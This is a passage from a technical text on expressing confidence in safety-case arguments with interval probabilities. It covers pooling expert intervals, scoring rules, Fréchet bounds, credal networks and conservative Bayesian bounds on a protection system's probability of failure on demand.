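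Overconfidence passes straight through to the bounds. In the earlier probability box, the expert's 90% and 99% limits of 0.001 and 0.01 kept the expected pfd to at most 0.0118. If such an expert's "90%" deserves only 60% and their "99%" only 90%, the limit becomes

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.1036

This is almost nine times worse. A credal set allows for what the expert left unspecified, but using one still means accepting the expert's stated judgements as correct. Analysts can reduce the problem slightly by choosing the confidence level carefully. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked for 80% ranges because people are typically less overconfident about these.

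### Verdicts and degrees of confidence

Few engineers are used to giving lower and upper probabilities for a claim like A, so some researchers ask them for something more familiar. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, the expert gives a verdict on each of the lowest claims in the argument and a degree of confidence in that verdict. The framework turns these answers into a belief function, which divides weight between "true" and "false" and can leave some uncommitted. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) uses an improved conversion and also offers a purely qualitative alternative.

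The method used to convert an expert's verdict and confidence into an interval affects the result. Suppose the verdict is 0.9, on a scale from 0 for outright rejection to 1 for outright acceptance, and the confidence in it is 0.8. One method leaves 0.2 uncommitted and splits the 0.8 in the proportions of the verdict. That puts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on "true" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 on "false", so the interval for the claim is 0.72 to 0.92. Another method treats the verdict as the middle of an interval of width 0.2, which gives 0.80 to 1. The lower probabilities differ by 0.08, although the expert's answers are the same. A sensible precaution is to show the expert the resulting interval and ask whether they accept it.

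### Three experts who disagree

Suppose that three people have judged subclaim A, that the requirements are complete. A verification engineer gives it a probability of 0.90 to 0.98, a plant operator 0.70 to 0.90, and an outside reviewer 0.85 to 0.99. There are three simple ways to combine these intervals:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Lowest lower bound to highest upper bound | 0.70 to 0.99 |
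| Average | (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.85)/3 to (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.99)/3 | About 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Intersection | Highest lower bound to lowest upper bound | 0.90 exactly |

Taking the intersection means assuming that all three experts are right, so any value outside even one interval is ruled out. Here the three experts disagree, yet the intersection is a single precise probability, only because the operator's upper bound happens to equal the engineer's lower bound. If the operator's upper bound had been 0.89, the intersection would have been empty. An empty intersection at least shows that someone is wrong. A very narrow one can also result from an expert's error, but it is easier to mistake for a reliable, precise estimate.

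Using the envelope requires only that at least one of the experts is right, and we need not know which. It preserves the full range of their opinions, but adding another opinion can never narrow it, and one extreme expert can make it nearly vacuous.

Averaging settles the disagreement by compromise. The averaged interval contains every probability you can get by picking one value from each expert's interval and taking the mean. It excludes more than half of the operator's interval, everything from 0.70 to about 0.82. With performance weights of 0.45 for the engineer, 0.10 for the operator and 0.45 for the reviewer, the result would be about 0.86 to 0.98, and the operator's interval would have little effect on it. That's reasonable if the operator is simply a poor judge of probabilities, but dangerous if the operator is the only one who remembers the slow leak that the requirements omit. The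 analyst should therefore ask why the operator's interval is lower before choosing a rule. If the reason is a specific defeater, someone should investigate it, whichever pooling rule the analyst chooses.

If all three experts gave 0.85 to 0.95, all these rules would return 0.85 to 0.95. None of them treats agreement as additional evidence, whereas Dempster's rule for combining belief functions can if the sources are independent. A precise treatment that replaced each of the original intervals with its midpoint would average 0.94, 0.80 and 0.92 to get about 0.89, which would hide the experts' disagreement.

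Averaging the endpoints is riskier for quantities than for probabilities. Suppose one engineer's 90% range for the number of demands per year is 1 to 3 and another's is 7 to 9. Averaging the endpoints gives 4 to 6, which both engineers think unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead leaves most of the probability on 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining the experts' stated points instead of their distributions increased prediction error, especially with equal weights.

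### Rewarding an honest interval

When an expert reports a single probability x rather than an interval, an analyst can assess the report with the Brier score, a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. The score is strictly proper, which means that experts minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. An expert who believes 0.8 and reports it expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.17.

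Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried to extend the Brier score to intervals. If the score uses whichever endpoint is closer to the outcome, the vacuous interval from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. Adding the interval's width to the penalty overcorrects, because an expert who honestly reports 0.25 to 0.75 then gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while a report of exactly 0.5 gets 1/4. They also tried scoring the two endpoints separately and adding the results. An expert who knows nothing and honestly reports 0 to 1 then gets a penalty of 2, but could get 1.5 by claiming exactly 0.5.

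These failures are instances of their impossibility result, mentioned earlier, which covers every continuous score consisting of a single number. A short argument shows why no such score can work. Each report on a claim can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its penalty if the claim is true on one axis and its penalty if the claim is false on the other. The precise reports from 0 to 1 form an unbroken curve. If an interval report falls on the worse side of the curve, some precise report is at least as good whether the claim is true or false, so the expert has no reason to report the interval. If it falls on the better side, some expert with a precise belief would gain by pretending to be unsure. If it falls on the curve, it gets the same penalties as a precise report.

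Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise this result slightly and use it against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that sets of probabilities are a better model of belief than single ones. They argue that these views are incompatible. The theorem is less damaging for a safety case, because it shows only that one kind of incentive is impossible. An interval could still be a good description of the evidence.

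One reply is to stop scoring the interval with a single number. Seidenfeld and colleagues found that separate scores can elicit the two endpoints, provided that experts choose the report whose worst expected penalty is smallest. For the lower endpoint, the expected penalty of reporting r is 1 + r² − 2rP, where P is the probability of the claim. If the expert's interval is 0.6 to 0.9, the worst case is P = 0.6, and the best report is then r = 0.6. A similar score elicits the upper endpoint, 0.9. The analyst has to compare reports on one score first and use the other only to break ties, because adding the two scores brings back the original problem.

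Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary score but ask which precise forecasts an expert would find acceptable under it. If "acceptable" means best according to at least one distribution in the credal set, the acceptable forecasts match the expert's set exactly. But if the expert chooses by the worst expected penalty, the Brier score yields only one number, which is 0.5 if the interval contains 0.5 and otherwise the endpoint nearest to 0.5. So the analyst has to know how the expert makes decisions. The analyst must also rely on the expert to list every acceptable forecast, because the score doesn't reward a complete list.

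Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that an imprecise forecast can be scored only relative to a decision, and they score it by the loss to a cautious user who acts on it. An honest forecast then scores at least as well as any other, but a different one may score equally well. For example, a regulator who requires a lower probability of 0.9 would reject the system whether the expert reported 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.6 to 0.7, so the expert has no incentive to get the upper endpoint right. Fröhlich and Williamson also show that the imprecise forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for precise forecasts the aims of scoring well and being calibrated coincide.

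Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, restore strict truthfulness by adding a lottery. The decision-maker promises to act on a weighted average of the expert's distributions and to draw the weights at random after receiving the report. The expert knows only the odds of each draw, and receives a share of the benefit from the decision. Suppose an expert believes 0.6 to 0.9, every weighting of the two endpoints is equally likely, and the payment follows the Brier score. The best precise report is 0.75, and its expected penalty is 0.0075 higher than that of the honest interval, because a single number can't match the weighted average under every draw. The scheme works only if experts judge their own prospects with the decision-maker's weights, and an expert who does so has, for this purpose, accepted an average of their probabilities. It also needs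 a decision that changes with every small change in the probability, which a choice between accepting and rejecting a system does not.

A precise Bayesian can avoid all this by scoring the average. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) did so for a medical expert system, converting imprecise assessments to precise ones before applying the Brier score. It cites an argument by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen that a network can process the case at hand using only the mean probability. The mean is enough for one case, but experts with the same mean can disagree greatly about a long run, as the example of ten successive plants showed.

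A firm that records experts' intervals for many claims can at least apply a simple check from *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). The number of claims that turn out to be true should fall between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If an expert gave 0.6 to 0.9 for each of ten claims, between six and nine should be true. The firm would have to wait until it knew which claims were true. It would also have to look at the widths of the intervals, because vacuous intervals (0 to 1) always pass. Scoring methods that give experts better incentives are still some way from practical use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes even the scoring work closest to its own as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol.

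## Carrying intervals up the argument to the top claim

Once experts have given an interval for each premise, an analyst has to work out what those intervals imply for the claim they support. This depends on how the premises are related, which experts rarely state. Suppose premise A has a probability of 0.8 and premise B has a probability of 0.7. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability is higher if they tend to be true together, and lower if one tends to be true when the other is false.

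### Fréchet bounds

The Fréchet bounds are the tightest limits that hold whatever the dependence is. They follow from one identity:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

We subtract the last term because P(A) + P(B) counts the cases in which both are true twice. Since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It also cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed P(A) or P(B), because each of them is true whenever both are. Therefore

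max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Putting these limits back into the identity gives

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

If claim A has probability 0.8 and claim B has probability 0.7, the probability that both are true is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the probability that at least one is true is between 0.8 and 1. The probability that both are true is 0.5 when A and B are never false together, because the doubts of 0.2 and 0.3 then add up. It is 0.7 when A is false only in cases where B is also false.

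For any number of claims, the lower limit for "and" is therefore one minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if the doubts add up to more than one. When the inputs are intervals, the analyst uses their lower ends for the lower limit and their upper ends for the upper limit, because raising an input never lowers the result.

### The shutdown system's three subclaims

Suppose the assessors settle on 0.80 to 0.95 for A (the requirements are complete), 0.70 to 0.90 for B (the software meets them) and 0.90 to 0.99 for C (plant conditions are as the designers assumed). The probability that all three are true is then:

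| Dependence | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.504 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.846 |
| Unknown | 1 − (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40 | Smallest of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 = 0.90 |

A precise treatment might assume independence and multiply the midpoints to get 0.875 × 0.80 × 0.945 = 0.66. Without that assumption, the same midpoints give a range of 0.62 to 0.80. So the experts' imprecision accounts for more of the width here than the unknown dependence does.

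Independence is hard to believe here. A company that rushed its hazard analysis probably rushed its coding as well, so A and B are likely to be true together or false together. If the assessors accept that learning some subclaims are true would never make another less likely, the product of the lower ends is a valid lower bound, and the interval becomes 0.504 to 0.90.

The experts can also judge the dependence directly, using the chain rule:

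P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

For example, the experts may think that B has a probability of 0.75 to 0.92 if the requirements are complete, and leave C at 0.90 to 0.99 if A and B are both true. The lower probability is then 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54, and the upper is 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.99 = 0.865. This calculation doesn't assume independence, but the experts have to estimate conditional probabilities, which is harder.

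### From the subclaims to the top claim

The interval from 0.40 to 0.90 is for "A, B and C are all true", not for the top claim, "the system is safe enough". If we take the sideclaim as certain for now, the top claim is true whenever A, B and C are all true, so it is at least as probable as their conjunction. The lower probability of 0.40 therefore also applies to the top claim.

The upper probability of the top claim does not behave the same way, because a failed argument leaves the claim without support but does not show that the system is unsafe. If A is false, the requirements omit some situation, but that situation may never arise at this plant, or the software may handle it correctly anyway.

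Let p be the probability that A, B and C are all true, and let q be the probability that the system is safe enough if at least one of them is false. Then

P(top claim) = p + (1 − p) × q

If nobody has made a judgement about q, it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the interval for the top claim is 0.40 to 1. An analyst who reported 0.40 to 0.90 would be telling the regulator that the system has at least a 10% chance of not being safe enough, which none of the experts has said. If the assessors judge that q is between 0.2 and 0.5, the lower probability rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the upper falls to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a method in which assessors make such conditional judgements at each step, and some uncertainty about the top claim remains even when the inputs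 are certain.

Evidence against the system can also reduce the upper probability. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a countercase, an argument for the negation of the top claim. If a countercase shows that the system is unsafe with probability at least 0.10, the top claim's upper probability is at most 0.90. But in their method, the developers must resolve every serious defeater before anyone calculates confidence, so the final case contains only arguments in favour, and we should expect its upper probability to be 1.

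The sideclaim is also uncertain. If its lower probability is 0.95, the top claim's lower probability falls from 0.40 to 0.35 if the dependence between the claims is unknown, or from 0.504 to 0.479 if they are independent. A step that isn't deductive lowers it further. If the top claim has only a 95% chance of being true when A, B, C and the sideclaim are all true, then 0.35 becomes 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for such a factor but prefer to avoid it.

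They also suggest a way to include the consequences of a mistaken argument in an estimate of risk:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't. The interval from 0.40 to 0.90 is the right one for P(ok) because it describes confidence that the argument is correct. Suppose the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.0001 if the argument is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. The overall pfd is then between 0.0011 and 0.0060. At least nine tenths of it comes from the case in which the argument is incorrect, so the assessors would gain more from a better estimate of R(not ok) than of R(ok).

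### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Safety cases sometimes support the same claim with two separate arguments, or legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose safety case used a two-legged argument for the software in the primary protection system. Such arguments often pair a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification with a statistical argument from testing.

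Suppose a verification argument for subclaim B is sound with probability 0.80 to 0.95, and a testing argument for B is sound with probability 0.70 to 0.90. If either is enough to establish B, we need the probability that at least one is sound. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is between 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the interval is 0.94 to 0.995. If the dependence is unknown, the interval is 0.80 to 1, and the testing argument does not raise the lower bound.

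An analyst can use these "or" formulas only if three conditions hold. Each line of argument must be sufficient on its own. The intervals must bound the probability that each line is sound, not confidence in the claim after seeing each piece of evidence. The experts must have considered all the evidence when judging both lines, because the results of one may change their opinion of the other.

The soundness of a line of evidence is different from confidence in the claim it supports. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, static analysis (checking the program without running it) gives 90%, and the two together give 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%. They interpret each figure as the share of possible problems that the evidence rules out. But suppose the assessors were already 90% confident before seeing the evidence. If static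 analysis alone leaves them at 90%, they have learned nothing from it, and adding it to the tests should leave them at 95%. The formula would still give 99.5%, because it would count their initial confidence twice.

If the assessors had started at 50%, the formula would do much better. Testing alone would then have raised the odds in favour of the claim from even to 19 to 1, and static analysis alone would have raised them to 9 to 1. If the two results are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim, Bayes' theorem gives combined odds of 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, or a probability of 99.4%.

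The independence formula can be badly wrong when arguments share a premise. Suppose the verification and testing arguments both rely on the specification, which is right with probability 0.90, and that each is otherwise sound with probability 0.95. Each argument is then sound with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.145² = 0.979 that at least one is sound. The correct figure is 0.90 × (1 − 0.05²) = 0.898, because neither argument is sound if the specification is wrong.

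Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence even without a shared premise. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real operation, they might reasonably suspect that they had also misunderstood other things, such as the requirements behind the proof. Using different people doesn't guarantee independence. Physicists around the world check one another's work, yet for over a century they were overconfident about the accuracy of constants such as the speed of light.

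In one published example, two lines of argument support the same claim. Each would give 90% confidence if its assumptions certainly held, but each set of assumptions has a 10% chance of being false, so one line alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The example makes two cautious assumptions: confidence is still only 90% when both sets of assumptions hold, and the claim is false when both sets are false. Confidence from both lines is then 0.9 × (1 − r), where r is the probability that both sets are false. This is 85.5% if r is 0.05, and 89.1% if r is 0.01, the value under independence. The Fréchet bounds allow any r from 0 to 0.1, so the second line adds between zero and nine percentage points.

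The paper also combines a testing argument of this kind with a proof that would make the claim certain if its assumptions held. If the two arguments' assumptions are independent of each other, confidence in the claim is 98.1%. If their dependence is unknown, the same figures give a range of 90% to 99%, and the lower end is the confidence the proof would give by itself.

Littlewood and Wright study a similar pair of lines with their network for a protective system. In one reasonably plausible example, adding verification to testing reduced the doubt to a third. But they also found cases in which entirely successful verification lowered confidence in the claim. This could happen, for example, if programs are easier to verify against specifications that omit difficult situations. A successful proof would then be some evidence that the specification is incomplete, which would cast doubt on the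 tests as well. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems. If it does, the experts can't keep their original 0.80 for the first line, and the lower bound of 0.80 for the pair no longer holds.

### Seven formulas for three subclaims

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the chain rule, they also give the second subclaim a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and the third a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true.

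| Formula | Calculation | Result | Relation between the subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All needed, dependence unknown |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All needed, independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | All needed, each building on the last |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Separate parts of the problem, equally important |
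| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Separate parts, unequally important |
| Largest | Largest of the three | 0.90 | One covers everything the others do |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Independent lines of support |

Unknown dependence explains only part of the spread from 0.55 to 0.997. The Fréchet bounds are 0.55 and 0.80 if all three subclaims must be true, and 0.90 and 1 if one is enough. These ranges don't overlap, so whether the top claim needs all three subclaims or only one matters more here than how the subclaims depend on each other.

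Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and sum-of-doubts formulas for every step. They now think that both give very low confidence in the top claim of any sizeable argument and take little account of how the argument works. A step logically requires all its subclaims to be true, but developers include several subclaims for different reasons. Some cover different circumstances, while others deal with the same circumstances in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic first and then choose a formula to suit the type of step. They still recommend the two older formulas as a supplementary check, because both are very sensitive to a single weak subclaim.

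The weighted average suits an argument that divides the problem into parts. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the parts cover the whole problem without overlapping gives 89.6%.

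This is a correct use of probability if the real situation will fall into exactly one part. It suits a claim about the next demand on a protective system, which will involve one hazard, the other, or some other combination. Over thirty years, however, a plant may well face both hazards at different times, and a claim that it will handle everything it meets is then true only if it handles both. The analyst would have to put most of the weight on the part where both hazards occur, or use a formula for "and".

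Averaging would also be wrong for the shutdown system, because A, B and C are all necessary. It would give a lower probability of (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80, which is twice the correct 0.40 and higher than the lower probability of B alone. Multiplying the doubts would give 1 − 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.994, which is near certainty despite substantial doubt about each claim.

The paper itself makes a similar choice. It argues that a program is correct because it passed its tests (97% confidence), its specification is correct (99%) and the oracle that judged the results is correct (92%). Averaging gives 96%, but these subclaims are not separate parts of a problem. If the argument needs all of them, the probability that it holds is between 88% and 92%. The program could be correct even if the argument fails, so the probability that it is correct could still be 96%, but the subclaims don't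 support that figure. The paper acknowledges that averaging ignores dependencies between the subclaims, and then builds a network for them.

A safety case that uses these formulas should therefore state the reason for choosing one at each step. With intervals, the analyst can also carry the results of more than one formula upwards when the type of step is disputed. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest trying the alternatives when correlations are unknown, and investigating further if they make a significant difference.

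### How the interval changes with the size of the argument

A real safety case may have dozens of premises. If all of them are necessary and independent, and each has a probability of 0.95 to 0.99, the intervals are:

| Number of claims | Independent | Dependence unknown | Product of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.74 |
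| 20 | 0.36 to 0.82 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.54 |

Twenty intervals that each look narrow can thus leave assessors unable to say whether the whole argument is more likely to hold than to fail. A calculation with precise probabilities would give 0.54. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise notes that small doubts in many leaves can add up to significant doubt.

A low result alone is not a reason to reject the formula. If the experts have said only that each of twenty claims has at least a 95% chance of being true, their statements still allow it to be certain that exactly one of the claims is false. If they find that absurd, they must know something about how the claims depend on each other, and the analyst can ask them what it is.

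The analyst should also check that the twenty premises are separate sources of doubt. Splitting one claim of 0.95 into ten parts does not create new doubt, so each part should have a confidence of about 0.995. Doubt can also be counted more than once when several branches use the same premise, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out can happen. Suppose two branches share a premise with a doubt of 0.10, and each has another premise with a doubt of 0.05. Adding the doubts branch by branch gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and so a lower bound of 0.70 on confidence. That bound is valid, but counting the shared premise once reduces the total doubt to 0.20 and gives a tighter bound of 0.80.

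Minor unresolved doubts accumulate in the same way. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten static analyser warnings needing manual review might be acceptable but a hundred might not. If each warning has a one in a thousand chance of hiding a serious fault, ten add at most 0.01 to the doubt, but a hundred may add up to 0.1.

To reach a lower probability of 0.90 at the top with twenty necessary claims, each claim needs a lower probability of about 0.9947 if they are independent and 0.995 if their dependence is unknown. The difference is tiny because small independent doubts rarely coincide. The difference is large when two lines of evidence are alternatives. If each has a doubt of 0.01, the combined doubt is 0.0001 if they are independent but could be as high as 0.01 if they aren't. Assessors should therefore question independence most where the argument relies on a second line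 of support.

### Networks with interval entries

When subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, an analyst can use a credal network, which is a Bayesian network whose probability tables contain intervals or, more generally, credal sets. For example, an expert could say that the oracle is correct with probability 0.90 to 0.98 if the specification is correct, and 0 to 0.10 if it isn't.

The usual interpretation of the diagram relies on strong independence. Choosing one value from every interval gives an ordinary Bayesian network. Different choices give different networks, but all have the same arrows and therefore the same independence assumptions. The bounds on a claim are its lowest and highest probabilities across these networks. The product for A, B and C, 0.504 to 0.846, comes from the simplest case, three nodes with no arrows between them.

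A credal network therefore still needs a correct diagram, even though its entries need not be exact. If the diagram lacks an arrow from the specification to the oracle, the two are independent in every network in the set, and widening the intervals will not reliably correct the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that there is no automatic way to derive a suitable network from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't include how its subclaims depend on each other. They recommend drawing a network only for steps with complex dependencies.

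The calculations can also take a long time. If every variable is either true or false and each entry can vary separately, the extreme results occur when every entry is at the lower or upper end of its interval. Twelve interval entries give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations and thirty give more than a billion, so an analyst can check them all only in a small network. Specialised algorithms avoid checking every combination, but no known method is fast for every large network. Ordinary Bayesian networks have the same problem in the worst case, but credal networks can have it even with simpler diagrams.

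### A testing network with intervals

For the program whose correctness they had assessed at 96% by averaging, Bloomfield and Rushby build a network with four nodes: the specification, the system, the oracle and the test results. They give the specification a 99% chance of being correct. The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct and 50% if it isn't, which makes its overall prior 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851. According to their software, a correct system passes the tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives

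0.9853 × 0.9851 / (0.9853 × 0.9851 + 0.3307 × 0.0149) = 0.9949

The incorrect system's high pass rate is largely due to the oracle, which may itself be incorrect. A second version of the network requires good evidence that the specification is testable before testing begins. This makes the oracle more likely to be correct and lowers an incorrect system's chance of passing to 13.33%.

They say that they "plucked from the air" the numbers in the example, so it is reasonable to ask how much depends on them. Suppose we keep a correct system's pass rate at 0.9853, let the prior range from 0.90 to 0.99, and let an incorrect system's pass rate range from 0.1333 to 0.3307, the values from the two versions. The lowest posterior combines the lowest prior with the highest pass rate for an incorrect system:

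0.9853 × 0.90 / (0.9853 × 0.90 + 0.3307 × 0.10) = 0.964

The highest combines the opposite ends:

0.9853 × 0.99 / (0.9853 × 0.99 + 0.1333 × 0.01) = 0.999

The posterior therefore runs from about 0.964 to 0.999, compared with the paper's single figure of 0.9949. The doubt (one minus the confidence) is about 26 times as large at the lower end as at the upper end, although the range looks narrow on a scale of confidence.

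An assessor can also use the intervals to find which input is most worth improving. In the worst case, the posterior is 0.964. Reducing an incorrect system's pass rate to 0.1333 raises it to 0.985, while raising the prior to 0.99 instead raises it to 0.997. So with these numbers, better evidence about how the developers built the system would help more than a better oracle. The paper recommends trying out different values in the network to learn how they affect the result, and an interval calculation covers all the values in the chosen ranges at once.

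If the system fails its tests, the inputs matter far more. The calculated chance that a system that fails is nevertheless correct is 59.21%, mainly because the prior was so high. With the same intervals as before, that chance could be anything from 13% to 68%.

The published example also contains a discrepancy. In the printed table, an incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so no mixture of the two can produce 33.07%. The tables as printed give pass rates of about 97.3% for a correct system and 14.1% for an incorrect one, and a posterior of 0.998. The error would be easy to miss in a safety case because 0.995 and 0.998 both look like very high confidence, although 0.995 implies more than twice as much doubt.

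We can also turn the example into a small credal network by giving the specification a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 and keeping every other entry in the printed tables. At 0.99 the posterior is 0.998, and at 0.90 it is 0.983, so the doubt grows nearly eightfold. The less reliable specification lowers the system's prior from 0.985 to 0.941. It also raises an incorrect system's pass rate from 0.14 to 0.26, because the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. A single mistake in the specification can therefore cause both a low prior and weak tests, so an analyst who picks the worst end of each interval separately is not necessarily being too pessimistic.

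## Updating a set of prior probabilities on test results

The testing network in the last section gave a range of posteriors because some of its inputs were ranges. To calculate such a range, we apply Bayes' theorem separately to every distribution in the credal set and report the smallest and largest posteriors. We exclude distributions that give the observed test result a probability of zero, because Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero.

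In the network, it was enough to check the ends of each interval. A credal set for a pfd, however, contains infinitely many curves, and finding the extreme ones is an optimisation problem. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. They usually report both extremes and use the gap between them to judge how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses similar mathematics but reports only the extreme that is worse for the safety claim. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), a robust analysis is used to check whether ignorance about the prior matters, while a conservative analysis is used to check whether the worst result is still acceptable, which makes it a case of the maximin rule for decisions.

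### The worst case for a single statement

CBI grew out of a problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The software in its primary protection system was originally supposed to have a pfd no worse than 0.0001, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the wider safety case then found that 0.001 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 0.0001, they could safely treat 0.001 as the true value. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when this reasoning is valid.

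Suppose an expert's doubt that the pfd is below y is x, and the expert says nothing else. As in the earlier probability box, the expected pfd is highest when each portion of the probability sits at the top of its range. Here 1 − x sits at y and x sits at 1, so

expected pfd ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001, the worst case is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 ≈ 0.0101, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. To justify a worst case of 0.001, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below 0.0001, far more than "fairly confident".

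A precise Bayesian might fit a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, to the same statement. Under Beta(1, b), the probability that the pfd exceeds y is (1 − y)^b. Setting 0.9999^b equal to 0.01 gives b ≈ 46,049, so the expected pfd is 1/(b + 1), or about 0.000022. The worst case is about 465 times higher, although both figures are consistent with the expert's statement.

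The gap narrows once the system passes some tests. After n failure-free demands, the Beta prior becomes Beta(1, b + n). For the worst case, Bishop and colleagues prove that the most pessimistic prior still has only two points, with 1 − x at y and x at some higher value z. The expected pfd is then

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

and the analyst looks for the z that makes it largest. For the expert's statement about 0.0001, the results are:

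| Failure-free demands | Worst-case expected pfd | Value of z | Expected pfd with the Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 1 | 0.000022 |
| 10 | 0.000453 | 0.091 | 0.000022 |
| 100 | 0.000137 | 0.010 | 0.000022 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 | 0.0011 | 0.000021 |
| 10,000 | 0.000100 | 0.0002 | 0.000018 |

A single success rules out a pfd of 1, so z must fall. A high pfd would raise the average a lot, but a system that had one would almost certainly have failed during the tests. A system with a pfd just above y could easily have passed, but it adds little to the average. The pfd that raises the average most is therefore between these extremes, at roughly y + 1/n. After 1,000 demands it is 0.0011, and a system with that pfd still has about a one in three chance of passing every test.

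For long runs, the worst case exceeds y by about 0.37x / ((1 − x)n). The first few dozen tests therefore reduce the worst case the most, because they eliminate the disastrous possibilities that the expert never excluded. The Beta prior hardly changes because it already behaves like a record of 46,000 failure-free demands. The analyst added that record by choosing the curve, since an expert who says "99%" has not claimed anything like it.

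### What tests cannot improve

The worst-case expected pfd never falls below y, however long the tests go on. All the favourable probability is assigned to a pfd of exactly 0.0001, the least favourable value that the expert's statement allows, and no run of successes can shift it lower. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too pessimistic for most experts, who would come to believe in a smaller pfd after enough successes.

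An expert could supply a second statement about a much lower pfd, but people are poor at judging such small probabilities. Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system might have no faults. In their example, the expert has 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.0005, and the worst-case pfd after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.000504. If the expert also has 10% confidence that the system has no faults, the worst case falls to 0.000423. It falls to 0.000189 with 50% confidence and to 0.000032 with 90%.

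Engineers can have better evidence about whether a system is perfect than about whether its pfd is tiny, though the first question may seem stranger. They may know that the system does something very simple and that someone has formally verified it. It is harder to see what evidence would support the view that a system is too complicated to be correct but will almost never fail.

### Several statements and a failure

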